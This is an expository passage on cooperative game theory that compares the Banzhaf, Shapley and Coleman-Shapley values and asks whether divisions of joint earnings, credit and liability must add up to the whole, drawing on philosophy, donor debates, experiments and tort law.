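The Banzhaf value of $v$ exactly divides $w(N)$ rather than $v(N)$, where $w$ is Dragan and Martinez-Legaz's "power game". In this game, $w(S)$ is the sum of the Banzhaf values of the members of $S$ when they play $v$ without the others. The Shapley value of $w$ is the Banzhaf value of $v$.

To prove this, note that removing players outside $S$ leaves the worths of all coalitions inside $S$ unchanged, and therefore their dividends too. The dividend formula for the Banzhaf total, applied to the players in $S$, gives

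$$w(S)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S}\frac{|T|}{2^{|T|-1}}\,\Delta_v(T).$$

A game has only one set of dividends, so those of $w$ must be

$$\Delta_w(T)=\frac{|T|}{2^{|T|-1}}\,\Delta_v(T).$$

The Shapley value divides each of them equally among the members of $T$:

$$Sh_i(w)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta_w(T)}{|T|}=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{2^{|T|-1}}=Ba_i(v).$$

This identity cannot by itself show that the Banzhaf value is a fair division, because the same construction works for much less attractive rules. For example, one rule gives each player half their Shapley value. If $w(S)$ is the total this rule gives the members of $S$ when $S$ plays alone, then $w$ is half of $v$, and the Shapley value of $w$ is the rule we started with. Any value that gives each member of a coalition $T$ the same fraction of $T$'s dividend, where the fraction depends only on the size of $T$, is the Shapley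 value of a game constructed this way. The identity is informative only if $w(S)$ is a quantity that somebody would want to divide.

In voting games, $w(S)$ is the expected number of decisive voters when only the members of $S$ take part. Felsenthal and Machover call this the sensitivity of the decision rule, meaning how readily it responds to the voters' wishes. Sensitivity is useful to know, but it behaves oddly when treated as something a group produces together. Suppose that any one of three members can pass a motion alone. One member playing alone is always decisive, so $w$ is 1. With two members $w$ is still 1, but with all three it falls to 3/4, because each member is decisive only if both of the others vote no. Adding the third member therefore reduces the total to less than one member has alone, and each member's share is 1/4.

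### Dividing the power to act

The sociologist James Coleman proposed a different total in 1971. His "power of a collectivity to act" is the proportion of coalitions that win, or equivalently the probability that a motion passes when everyone tosses a fair coin. Casajus and Huettner, in *The Coleman-Shapley-index*, apply the Shapley value to this measure. Let $c(S)$ be the probability that a motion passes when only the members of $S$ can support it. A coalition $T$ inside $S$ votes yes in full with probability $1/2^{|T|}$, so $T$ has the dividend $\Delta_v(T)/2^{|T|}$ in the game $c$, and each voter's index is

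$$CS_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{\Delta_v(T)}{|T|\,2^{|T|}}.$$

These numbers sum to $c(N)$, the committee's power to act. For three members and three voting rules, the totals compare as follows:

| | Unanimity | Majority | One member suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf total | 3/4 | 3/2 | 3/4 |
| Shapley-Shubik total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coleman-Shapley total | 1/8 | 1/2 | 7/8 |
| Coleman-Shapley index of each member | 1/24 | 1/6 | 7/24 |

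The Banzhaf value has a simple relation to the same measure. If player $i$ never supports a motion, the probability of passing falls from $c(N)$ to $c(N\setminus\{i\})$. This loss is the sum of $\Delta_v(T)/2^{|T|}$ over the coalitions that contain $i$, so

$$Ba_i(v)=2\bigl(c(N)-c(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr).$$

A player's Banzhaf value is therefore twice how much the committee's power to act would fall without that player's support. These losses can overlap. Under unanimity, the committee's power to act is 1/8, and it falls to zero if any one of the three players withdraws support, so the three losses sum to 3/8. The Coleman-Shapley index instead gives the players shares that sum to 1/8.

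Casajus and Huettner use this to split the Banzhaf value into a voter's own power and the voter's effect on the others' power through the threat to block every motion. The two parts add up exactly to the Banzhaf value if their index of a voter's own power is doubled, which gives a dictator a power of 1 instead of 1/2. In the majority game, each member's doubled index is 1/3. If one member blocks everything, the other two need each other, and their doubled indices fall from 1/3 to 1/4. These two losses of 1/12 plus the first member's own 1/3 equal the Banzhaf value of 1/2.

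The doubled Coleman-Shapley index can also be interpreted as a probability, as *Generalized Coleman-Shapley indices and total-power monotonicity* (Haimanko, 2019) shows. Each voter takes an active interest in the motion with probability $q$, and the active voters declare their support in random order. A voter's power is the probability of turning the growing coalition into a winning one, given that the voter is active. This gives the Shapley-Shubik index when $q=1$, so that everybody is active, and the doubled index when $q=1/2$.

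Haimanko studies how the total changes when more coalitions can win. A committee can act more easily if it moves from unanimity to majority rule, and more easily still if it then lets any single member pass a motion. The Coleman-Shapley total rises at each step, but the Banzhaf total rises and then falls back to where it started. Haimanko proves that a semivalue's total never falls when winning coalitions are added if and only if the semivalue is a mixture of the generalised Coleman-Shapley indices. The Shapley-Shubik index is such a mixture, since its total never changes, but the Banzhaf value is not. The sum of members' Banzhaf values is therefore unsuitable as a measure of what a group can achieve together.

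Casajus and Huettner go further and recommend their Coleman-Shapley index over the Banzhaf value for measuring a voter's influence on whether a proposal passes. The choice between them depends on whether the power to stop a proposal counts as influence. Felsenthal and Machover insist that I-power treats yes and no alike. The Banzhaf value does this, giving each member 1/4 both when everybody must agree and when one member suffices. The Coleman-Shapley index gives each member 1/24 in the first case and 7/24 in the second. A member who mainly wants to prevent bad proposals would choose unanimity from the three rules in the table, but unanimity scores lowest on the index.

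## Must a fair division hand out exactly the worth of the grand coalition?

A fair division of a jointly earned sum should hand out all of it, provided that the money is available and nobody outside the group has a claim to it. Payments are limited by the money available, whereas measures of influence can add up to any total. This argument supports the efficiency axiom only if $v(N)$ is the amount the players have to divide. It may not be, because in some games the players could earn more by splitting into groups, and in others they cannot all work together. A rule that always hands out everything can also weaken the players' incentive to earn the money.

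### Payments that miss the total

Suppose three players share a prize of 100 under majority rule, and a trustee pays them according to their Banzhaf values. Each is due 50, so the trustee needs 150. Without outside money, the trustee could pay two players in full and the third nothing, or cut everyone's payment. Either choice requires a rule beyond the Banzhaf value to determine who gets what.

An outsider could supply the missing 50. If the accounts record this as a payment of −50 to the outsider, the four amounts again sum to 100. Actual payments always add up once the accounts include everyone who pays or receives money. Efficiency requires them to add up with only the players included.

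Under unanimity, each player is due 25 and the trustee has 25 left over. If the trustee burns it, everyone is worse off than they could be. If the trustee keeps it, nothing is wasted, but there is a fourth recipient. This payment could be justified as a fee for the trustee's work, but the size of the Banzhaf remainder doesn't depend on that work.

The objection to waste is a reason to hand out everything, but it does not determine who should get the remainder, so it gives no reason to prefer one way of correcting an inefficient value over another.

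### Unfair, or only wasteful?

The philosopher John Broome denies that fairness requires handing out everything. In "Fairness" (1990), he argues that fairness concerns claims, which are duties owed to the person who receives the good, and requires satisfying them in proportion to their strength. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, illustrate the theory with a debtor, Romeo, who owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong, so Romeo should repay the same fraction of each. Paying 10 and 30 satisfies half of each claim, and paying 5 and 15 satisfies a quarter. On Broome's theory both are perfectly fair, even though Romeo keeps 20 in the second case.

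On Broome's account, giving every player nothing would also be fair. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, quotes Broome's remark that if all candidates get the same, "fairness has been perfectly achieved", even when they get nothing. Piller adds that Broome does not approve of leaving debts unpaid. On this account, claims should be satisfied, and satisfied proportionally, but fairness requires only proportionality.

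The reason for separating the two is clearest when people have equal claims to a good that cannot be divided. Giving it to one of them satisfies only that person's claim. A lottery gives them equal chances but still ends in unequal treatment, and only withholding the good treats them equally throughout. Usually the benefit of using the good outweighs this inequality, so one should hold the lottery. Broome considers the theory's explanation of why lotteries are fair the main argument for it. Piller points out that rivals sometimes prefer the good to go unused, as when two firms would each rather see a public resource withheld than lose it to the other.

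Money can be divided, so equal treatment never requires throwing any away. But Broome's distinction still matters for values. On his view, three indispensable partners who each receive 25 from a prize of 100 have been treated perfectly fairly, and the loss of the other 25 is a different kind of wrong. We should then demand that a division be efficient as well as fair.

Several philosophers disagree. Ben Saunders (2010) argues that if I have the money I promised you, it is unfair of me to keep it or burn it, however I treat my other creditors. Wintein and Heilmann develop this into a theory of fairness that includes absolute claims, which the distributor owes in full whatever other people are owed. Abram has such a claim to 20, so receiving only 10 is unfair to Abram even if Benvolio does no better.

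Their treatment of joint projects comes closest to the efficiency axiom. Anna has worked one day a week on a project and Beta three, and a trustee has to divide its value of 20 between them. Neither has an absolute claim to the 20, since each should get only a part, but they produced it together, so as a group they have an absolute claim to all of it. The fair division is 5 and 15, in proportion to their work. A trustee who paid them 2.50 and 7.50 would respect the same ratio but treat the pair unfairly by keeping 10.

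On this account, whether a fair division must hand out everything depends on where the money came from. If Marta owes two people 20 and 10 and has 60, fairness requires her to pay them 30 in total but doesn't determine what happens to the rest. If the same two people had invested 20 and 10 in a joint project now worth 60, they should get 40 and 20. A cooperative game specifies what each coalition can obtain but not who is entitled to it. If $v(N)$ includes a public subsidy or income from someone else's patent, the players' joint claim may be smaller than $v(N)$.

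In *How to be absolutely fair Part II*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) make efficiency an explicit requirement of fairness and show that it can conflict with proportionality. Suppose Romeo has 80 and owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio, but Abram's claim is twice as strong because he needs the money more. Efficiency requires Romeo to hand out all 80, which he can do without overpaying anyone only by repaying both debts in full. Proportionality requires him to satisfy Abram's claim twice as fully as Benvolio's, so he can pay at most 20 to Abram and 30 to Benvolio, which leaves 30 undistributed. No rule can therefore always be efficient, pay nobody more than they are owed, and satisfy claims in proportion to their strength.

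Wintein and Heilmann give priority to efficiency here, and they are surely right, since withholding 30 from Benvolio does not help Abram. Efficiency and proportionality conflict only because no creditor may receive more than he is owed. In Anna and Beta's project, each person can claim up to the whole 20, so a proportional share can never exceed a claim. The two requirements are therefore always compatible when people divide something they produced together and no one's claim is capped below the total.

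Wintein and Heilmann acknowledge that they assume, rather than argue, that fairness has an absolute side. The dispute is partly about the word "fair", because Broome would also tell the trustee to hand over the full 20. The two views differ over a trustee who holds back part of the money for a good purpose, such as a repair fund that Anna and Beta never agreed to. Broome could call this fair if each contributes in proportion, but Wintein and Heilmann would call it unfair to the pair, even if the purpose justifies it. Neither view supports paying out Banzhaf values that leave a remainder for no reason.

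### When separate groups would earn more

In another of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, Anton sells pizzas for 10 and Bernard sells ice creams for 6, and they offer a combined ticket for 14. One way to divide the 14 is to give Anton 10 and Bernard 4, if neither may receive more than his regular price and Anton's claim is twice as strong because he sold twice as many of the tickets.

If we treat this as a game with worths of 10, 6 and 14, efficiency requires the two payments to sum to 14. But the objection to waste now points to a different total, because selling the products separately brings in 16. (The ticket may still be good business if it attracts customers who would otherwise buy nothing, but then 10 and 6 are not what the two would have earned on their own.)

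Sylvain Béal and colleagues (2021) propose cohesive efficiency for games of this kind. It requires the payoffs to sum to the largest total the players can earn by dividing themselves into groups in any way, including staying together. For example, suppose three players earn 3 each alone. Players 1 and 2 work well together and earn 8, but player 3 gets in the way, so that either of the other two earns only 4 together with player 3. All three together earn 9. The best arrangement is for players 1 and 2 to work together and player 3 to work alone, which yields 11. The Shapley value divides 9, and there are at least two ways of adapting it to divide 11:

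| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 11/3 | 11/3 | 5/3 | 9 |
| Shapley value plus equal shares of the missing 2 | 13/3 | 13/3 | 7/3 | 11 |
| Shapley value if every coalition may split up | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Adding equal shares leaves player 3 with 2/3 less than the 3 that player 3 earns alone. That 2/3 goes to two people who work separately and gain nothing from player 3's efforts. The last row avoids this by first raising each coalition's worth to the most its members could earn in separate groups. Players 1 and 3 together, for example, are then worth 6 instead of 4. Each group in the best arrangement keeps what it earns.

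Cohesive efficiency is incompatible with additivity. Suppose that in one game, two players earn 1 each alone and nothing together. In a second game, they earn nothing alone and 2 together. The most they can earn in total, whether together or apart, is 2 in each game. In the sum of the two games, they earn 1 each alone and 2 together, so the best total is still 2, but the payoffs under an additive value would have to total 4. Shapley's theorem therefore does not carry over if we simply replace efficiency with cohesive efficiency.

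The right total depends on what the players can do. If they are free to separate, they can get 11, so an efficient division of 9 wastes 2. If the law requires them to operate as one firm, they have only 9 and cannot divide 11. The Banzhaf values in this example are 7/2, 7/2 and 3/2, which sum to 8.5 and match neither total.

### When the players cannot all cooperate

Sometimes the grand coalition would be the most productive but cannot form. Suppose there are three players. One alone earns nothing, any two can earn 6, and all three can earn 12, but only players 1 and 2 are in contact. Myerson's model divides players into components, which are groups whose members are linked to each other, directly or through others, but not to anybody outside. Here players 1 and 2 form one component and player 3 forms another.

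Component efficiency requires the members of each component to receive exactly what that component is worth. The Myerson value satisfies it and gives the players 3, 3 and 0. These payoffs sum to 6, half of $v(N)$, so Funaki and colleagues list the Myerson value with the Banzhaf value among the solutions that fail efficiency.

The two values miss $v(N)$ for different reasons, however. The Myerson payoffs fall 6 short because the players never earn that 6. The Banzhaf value can miss the total even when all the players work together and earn $v(N)$. Adding 2 to each Myerson payoff would make the payoffs sum to $v(N)$, but the players would be promised 12 when they have earned only 6. This correction makes sense only if the network restricts negotiation and not production, as when three people run an assembly line together but only two of them talk to each other about pay.

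The same ambiguity arises when the players belong to fixed groups. Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze (1974) treated the groups as separate producers, such as independent companies. Their value applies the Shapley value within each group, so if players 1 and 2 form one group and player 3 another, the payoffs are again 3, 3 and 0. Guillermo Owen (1977) treated the groups as blocs that bargain inside the grand coalition, such as departments of one company. His value averages each player's marginal contributions over the arrival orders that keep members of the same group together. It gives the players 4.5, 4.5 and 3, which sum to 12.

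Martino's games with forbidden coalitions have several candidates for the total to be divided. Suppose players 1 and 3 refuse to work together. Players 1 and 2 can earn 6, players 2 and 3 can earn 4, and player 2 alone can earn 1, while the other two earn nothing alone.

- A weighted average of the worths of the largest possible coalitions gives 5 if the two pairs have equal weight.
- Martino's "simplicial efficiency" adds the worths of the largest coalitions and subtracts the worth of their overlap, which gives $6+4-1=9$.
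- Cohesive efficiency, applied to the coalitions that can form, gives 6.

If player 2 can take part in only one project, the players can earn at most 6, and a total of 9 would require outside money. A total of 9 makes sense if player 2 can join both projects, provided the 1 that player 2 earns alone is counted only once. If a coin decides which pair forms, the players can expect an average of 5. They will earn either 6 or 4, so a trustee who always pays out 5 needs a reserve. The totals 6, 9 and 5 each satisfy some version of efficiency, but we need the facts about production to know which one the players can share.

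### Sharing everything and the incentive to work

So far we have assumed that the money has already been earned. In "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström studied teams whose output depends on effort that nobody can observe, so that pay can depend only on the team's output. He proved that if output rises smoothly with effort and the members always share exactly what they produce, no sharing rule can sustain the effort levels that maximise output minus the cost of effort, because at those levels somebody always gains by working less.

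People work as hard as is best for the team only if each additional unit of output raises their own pay by a full unit. With two members, total pay would have to rise by two units for each additional unit of output, but it rises by only one if the members share exactly what they produce.

The same problem arises in a small example where output is not smooth. Two people produce 24 if both work, 8 if only one works, and nothing if neither does. Working costs each of them 10 in effort. The best outcome is for both to work, which leaves a gain of $24-20=4$, whereas one person working alone produces less than the effort costs.

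Suppose they split the output equally. If both work, each receives 12, which leaves 2 after subtracting their effort. If one stops working, that person receives half of 8, which is 4, with no effort to subtract. So each prefers to leave the work to the other. Neither wants to work alone for 4 either, so they produce nothing.

Dividing the output unequally does not help. If either person shirks alone, output falls from 24 to 8. To deter both, each person's pay must fall by at least 10, or 20 in total. Under exact sharing, total pay falls by only 16.

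Suppose each person receives their full marginal product, which is $24-8=16$. Each gains 6 by working and nothing by shirking, so both are willing to work. But the payments total 32 and the output is only 24, so somebody outside the team has to cover the gap of 8.

The outsider can recover the money by charging each person 4 in advance. When both work, each has 12 left after the fee, for a total of 24, and the outsider breaks even. If output falls to 8, the outsider pays nothing and keeps both the 8 and the fees. The members therefore cover the gap themselves, and the outsider's role is to take the money when output falls short.

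Holmström also describes a group penalty that needs no fees. In this example, the two could receive 12 each if output is 24 and nothing if it is lower. If one works, the other then gains 2 by working and 0 by shirking. The rule leaves money undivided only after someone has shirked. The efficiency axiom forbids even this, because it requires full division in every game, including those the penalty is meant to prevent.

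After a shortfall, both members would rather divide the 8 than lose it, so they will ignore the penalty unless an outsider has a right to the money. But that outsider would profit from a shortfall and could pay one member 3 to shirk. The member would give up a gain of only 2, and the outsider would keep 5. The penalty also doesn't help if each member expects the other to shirk, since a member who works alone gets no pay.

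This argument against exact sharing depends on effort being hidden. If a trustee could see who worked, they could split the output of 24 equally when both people work and give all 8 to a lone worker. This would distribute the whole output in every case, and neither person would gain by leaving the work to the other.

Hidden effort does not justify paying Banzhaf values either. In the two-person example, the Banzhaf and Shapley values both split the 24 equally. If three indispensable players can earn a prize of 1 and working costs each of them 0.3, the Shapley payment of 1/3 is enough to keep all three working, but the Banzhaf payment of 1/4 is not.

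### How people divide joint earnings

Experiments can show what people consider a fair division, but only among the divisions the experimenters allow. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) asked 286 people to divide money among three others whose worth depended on how they were combined. They paid the people deciding a fixed amount for each decision, so the deciders had nothing to gain from choosing one division over another.

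The experiment had three versions. In the quiz version, three recipients answered trivia questions to earn fictitious objects, such as a bicycle frame or a wheel, and matching combinations of objects were worth money. The deciders saw only what each combination of recipients was worth, and at the end the experimenters carried out one randomly chosen decision. The second version was identical except that the recipients got the objects at random. The third described three hypothetical musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio, with all the amounts multiplied by ten.

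Each decider faced seven games, in which a recipient alone was always worth nothing. De Clippel and Rozen excluded the 12 people who divided the money unequally in the last game, where all three recipients were in identical positions. The table shows the average divisions in four of the other games, with the musicians' amounts divided by ten. It lists the pairs in the order 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3.

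| Worths of the pairs | Worth of all three | Shapley value | Average, quiz | Average, musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 30; 30; 0 | 24.30; 24.36; 11.34 | 24.85; 25.61; 9.54 |
| 40, 40, 0 | 40 | 26.67; 6.67; 6.67 | 17.70; 11.42; 10.88 | 21.69; 8.93; 9.38 |
| 40, 40, 0 | 70 | 36.67; 16.67; 16.67 | 27.71; 21.57; 20.72 | 33.06; 18.23; 18.71 |
| 80, 60, 40 | 90 | 40; 30; 20 | 34.02; 29.04; 26.94 | 37.35; 29.59; 23.06 |

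The averages lie between equal division and the Shapley value, and a mixture of the two fits them closely. The weight on the Shapley value was 0.368 in the quiz version, 0.369 when the objects were random and 0.613 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned their objects made almost no difference. De Clippel and Rozen suggest that deciders who could not tell how hard the quiz was may have treated its results as random.

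The averages also support symmetry and, with a few exceptions, additivity. The games in the second and third rows differ only in the worth of all three recipients together, which is 30 higher in the third. If people divide that extra 30 equally, additivity predicts 10 more for each recipient, and in the quiz version the averages rose by 10.01, 10.15 and 9.84. The null player axiom clearly fails, since recipient 3 adds nothing to any coalition in the first row but received between 9 and 13 of the 60 on average in every version.

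The experiment could not test efficiency, because the deciders had to hand out exactly the whole sum unless they skipped the game. The second row is the glove market with a prize of 40, for which the Banzhaf values are 30, 10 and 10. Nobody could have chosen that division, since it adds up to 50.

The results also don't favour the Shapley weights over the Banzhaf weights, because additive normalisation turns the Banzhaf value into the Shapley value in every three-player game. Games with four recipients could distinguish between them. A test of efficiency itself would have to let the deciders leave some of the money undistributed.

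Ultimatum games provide little evidence about whether an impartial trustee would ever think it fair to leave part of a joint sum undivided. In these games, one person proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. Responders often give up money by rejecting low offers, but doing so also punishes the proposer, whereas de Clippel and Rozen's deciders had nobody to punish.

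## Must shares of credit and blame add up to the whole?

Shares of credit or blame must add up to the whole when they divide a fixed amount, such as a bill for damages, or when someone will add them together. They need not when they measure how much difference each person made. A person deciding what to do needs to know that difference, and a share of the joint result can be a poor guide to it.

### Counterfactual credit

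The simplest measure of the difference a player made is counterfactual credit, which is what the group achieved minus what it would have achieved without that player:

$$C_i(v)=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

Everyone's credit is 1 in the three-player unanimity game, for a total of 3, and 0 in the majority game.

Courts use a similar test, the but-for test, when they ask whether a harm would have happened without somebody's act. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man dead. Any one of the three wounds would have killed him, so under the but-for test no marksman caused the death. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual credit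 of 0. An efficient value that treats identical players alike gives each of them half the credit.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed another remedy in 2004, which Lagnado and colleagues build on. Let $k$ be the smallest number of other things that would have to change before a person's act made the difference. The person's degree of responsibility is then $1/(k+1)$. This solves the problem of the marksmen. Each would have been decisive if the other two had not fired, so each has a degree of 1/3, and the three degrees sum to 1. But the total is not always 1. When a committee of three votes 3–0 under majority rule, a member becomes decisive as soon as one other vote changes, so each member has a degree of 1/2 and the total is 3/2.

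### Parfit's rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people who want to do the most good should ignore their share of a joint result. He called the opposite idea the "share-of-the-total view" and listed it first among five mistakes in moral mathematics.

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to do this, and you can either join them as a fifth or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If you join, your share of the hundred lives saved by the five of you is 20, which is more than 10. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so if you join them, ten people die needlessly.

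Parfit tries to repair the view by subtracting from your share whatever the others lose when you join. Each of the other four has a share of 25 without you and 20 with you, so together they lose 20. Your corrected share is $20-20=0$, so you should save the ten.

The correction must also include what your joining adds to the others' shares, as the Second Rescue Mission shows. In this case only four people can help, all four are needed to save the hundred lives, and you could save fifty lives elsewhere. Your share of the hundred is 25, so the view still implies that you should leave, and fifty fewer people would be saved. The other three have shares of 25 each if you join and nothing if you don't, so your credit should be $25+75=100$.

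Each of the four rescuers now has a credit of 100 for the same hundred lives. Parfit sees no objection to this, since each saves the hundred with the help of the others. The corrected credit is the number of lives that depend on your act, and Parfit recommends considering that number directly.

Parfit's correction leads to counterfactual credit only because the shares add up. Let $x_j$ be player $j$'s share when everybody takes part and $y_j$ the share when player $i$ stays away. Player $i$'s corrected credit is

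$$x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(x_j-y_j)=\sum_{j\in N}x_j-\sum_{j\neq i}y_j=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}),$$

and the last step uses efficiency twice, once with player $i$ and once without. Banzhaf values do not satisfy it, so the same correction gives different results:

| | First mission: your value | First mission: corrected | Second mission: your value | Second mission: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 20 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
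| Banzhaf | 25 | 75 | 12.5 | 50 |

Someone who relied on corrected Banzhaf values would join the first mission, where they are not needed, and see no difference between joining the second mission and saving the fifty. Efficiency is useful in this calculation, but someone who can count the lives directly doesn't need any shares.

Counterfactual measures give no credit to any of the five people who stand on the platform in the Third Rescue Mission, because four were enough and so none of them made a difference. But Parfit argues that an act that benefits nobody by itself can still be what a person ought to do, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. Likewise, if two people shoot a third and either shot alone would have killed, both act wrongly because together they kill.

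Parfit therefore attributes the result to a group, which he defines as the smallest set of people who would have changed it by acting differently. In the Third Rescue Mission, any two of the five rescuers form such a set, so there are ten smallest groups instead of one. Parfit concedes that his definition needs an addition to handle this. He never divides the hundred lives among the rescuers.

### Should donors maximise their share?

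Sempere's essay recommends that people maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual credit. It started a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time.

In its first example, Alice and Bob have \$1,000 each. They can together fund project P, which costs \$2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate project that costs \$1,000 and produces 10. If both fund P, each has a counterfactual credit of 15, because P needs both donations. If they fund separate projects, each has a counterfactual credit of 10. Donors who maximise counterfactual credit would therefore choose P and produce 15 units instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each with P and 10 each with separate projects, so donors who maximise their Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

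This is a coordination problem. If Bob funds P, Alice does the most good by funding P too, but if Bob funds a separate project, she should fund a separate one too. Alice makes the right choice in each case by asking what difference she makes, but both donors can still get stuck with the worse outcome. Parfit discusses such cases and adds a duty to ask whether one belongs to a group that could do better, and to persuade its members if possible. That duty solves Alice and Bob's problem without dividing any credit.

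A commenter on the forum cited Parfit against Sempere and changed the example so that Bob has already paid \$1,000 to P. Alice can now complete P and create 15 units, or fund her own project and create 10. If she chooses by Shapley value, which is 7.5 for P and 10 for her own project, she funds her own project and makes the world worse. Another commenter replied that this calculation applies the Shapley value to the wrong game, because it treats Bob's payment as if he could still take it back.

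The reply is correct. When both donors are free, each can produce 10 alone, and the Shapley value splits the 15 from P equally. When Bob's money is stuck in P, he can produce nothing without Alice, while she can still produce 10 without him. Her Shapley value from completing P is then 10 plus half of the additional 5, which is 12.5. If she funds her own project instead, the total and her Shapley value are both 10, so she should complete P.

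The same method works for Parfit's First Rescue Mission. You can save ten people on your own, and you are needed on the platform if only three others turn up. If we count both possibilities, your Shapley value is 26 if you join the other four and 28 if you save the ten. The difference of 2 is one fifth of the ten additional lives. In general, if a player's choice changes only $v(N)$, the player's Shapley value changes by $1/n$ of that amount, so the choice that maximises the player's Shapley value also maximises $v(N)$.

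This does not depend on efficiency. The Banzhaf value changes by $1/2^{n-1}$ of the same amount. Both values rise with the total, so a player who follows either one will choose the better act. But to calculate either value, the player must already know the total that each choice would produce.

Other participants replied that large funders deal with one another repeatedly, so no donor's decision is ever quite fixed. This matters, but it is a reason to predict the others' reactions or make an agreement with them. If Alice's withdrawal would cause Bob to move his money somewhere useful, she should include that in her estimate of what would happen without her.

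### Counting each result once

The case for shares that add up is stronger when they are meant to record what a group has done. Sempere supposes that saving a life takes four parties: a charity that does the work, an evaluator that researches it, a philosopher who popularises it and a donor who gives \$5,000. Each can truthfully report that a life depended on them, and a reader who adds up the reports will count four lives. The EA Forum's *Shapley values* page recommends using Shapley values to correct for this, which would credit each party with a quarter of a life.

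The adjusted figure can mislead a donor. If \$5,000 is credited with a quarter of a life, saving one life appears to cost \$20,000. That is correct if all four would have to spend another \$5,000 each to save another life. If the other three have already done their part and could help a second person at no extra cost, the next life costs only \$5,000. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. That claim is too strong, because the donor and the person compiling the annual total need different numbers.

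A known total also makes it easy to catch mistakes. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has one vacancy and seven equally qualified applicants, and the person hired will produce 100 units of benefit. Sempere gives the organisation a Shapley value of 85.71 and each applicant 2.38, but these sum to 102.4 instead of 100. They are the values for six applicants. With seven, the organisation gets 87.5 and each applicant about 1.79. Counterfactual credits, here 100 for the organisation and 0 for each applicant, can't be checked this way because nobody knows in advance what they should sum to.

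Shares that add up to the whole can still depend on how the players are listed. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 3 million people and a small charity whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one player, the charity gets credit for half of the additional vaccinations, or 250,000. If the state counts as ten agencies, all of them indispensable, the charity gets one eleventh, or about 45,000. The charity does the same work in both cases, and both sets of shares sum to 3.5 million.

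One forum commenter wondered whether the Banzhaf value would be better for assigning credit, since it gives up efficiency but merging two players leaves their combined value unchanged (2-efficiency). The commenter could not tell which set of properties suited the purpose. 2-efficiency did not protect the other partner when a firm in a joint venture split into subsidiaries, and it does not protect the charity here. Counting the state as ten agencies instead of one cuts the charity's Banzhaf value from 250,000 to about 490. The eleven players together get credit for only about 5,400 of the additional 500,000 vaccinations, so the Banzhaf value is a poor choice for a public record.

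### Sharing the bill for a single harm

Courts that order several wrongdoers to compensate a victim have a fixed amount to divide. Suppose a careless driver causes an injury that costs the victim 60. The ambulance crew then makes a mistake that adds 30, and a surgeon makes another that adds 30 more. Neither of the later harms could have happened without the earlier ones, and the victim's total loss is 120.

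*How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) treats such cases as games. The worth of a group of wrongdoers is its potential damage, the harm they would have caused without the others. Here it is 60 for the driver alone, 90 for the driver and the crew, and 120 for all three. It is only 60 for the driver and the surgeon, because the surgeon's mistake depends on the crew's. It is 0 for any group without the driver.

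| | Driver | Crew | Surgeon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 120 | 60 | 30 | 210 |
| Banzhaf value | 82.5 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 |
| Shapley value | 85 | 25 | 10 | 120 |
| Weighted Shapley value | 95 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 120 |

If each of the three paid for all the harm that depended on them, the victim would collect 210 for a loss of 120. If they paid their Banzhaf values, the victim would collect 7.5 less than the loss. The Shapley value divides each part of the harm equally among the people who were necessary for it. A weighted Shapley value divides each part in proportion to fixed weights. The last row gives the driver twice the weight of the others, as a court might if the driver was twice as much at fault.

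Dehez and Ferey call a division of the total damage acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, which in this game means that no group pays more than the harm that would not have happened without it. These divisions make up the core, and Dehez and Ferey show that they are exactly the weighted Shapley values. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) connect this to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In the example, causation determines who shares each part of the harm, and responsibility determines the weights.

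*Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) applies the same approach to firms that have fixed prices together and owe their customers compensation. It requires, among other things, that the division not depend on the currency or on whether the firms measure their sales in tons or kilograms. It concludes that the Shapley value is the single best way to divide the damages.

In all these cases, efficiency follows from the purpose of compensation, which is to cover the victim's loss and no more. The court still has to choose the weights.

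Punishments for a shared crime do not have to add up to a fixed total. If three people plan and commit a murder together, each receives a separate prison sentence rather than a share of one. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, note that many US states treat every participant in a felony as causally responsible for a death that results from it.

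Experiments by Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that ordinary people nevertheless take some account of how many people acted together. In the first, 1,002 participants rated on a seven-point scale how much punishment a person deserved. Some read about a lone offender, such as a climber who knowingly straps a friend into a faulty harness, and others read about three people who did the same thing together. When the victim died, participants assigned less punishment to a member of the group than to a lone offender, whether or not the death was intended. The ratings did not differ significantly when a murder attempt failed. Keshmirian and colleagues infer that people see each member of a group as less of a cause of the death. Ratings on a seven-point scale have no meaningful sum, so the results do not show that people think a group deserves the same total punishment as one offender.

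### Blame for what nobody could repair alone

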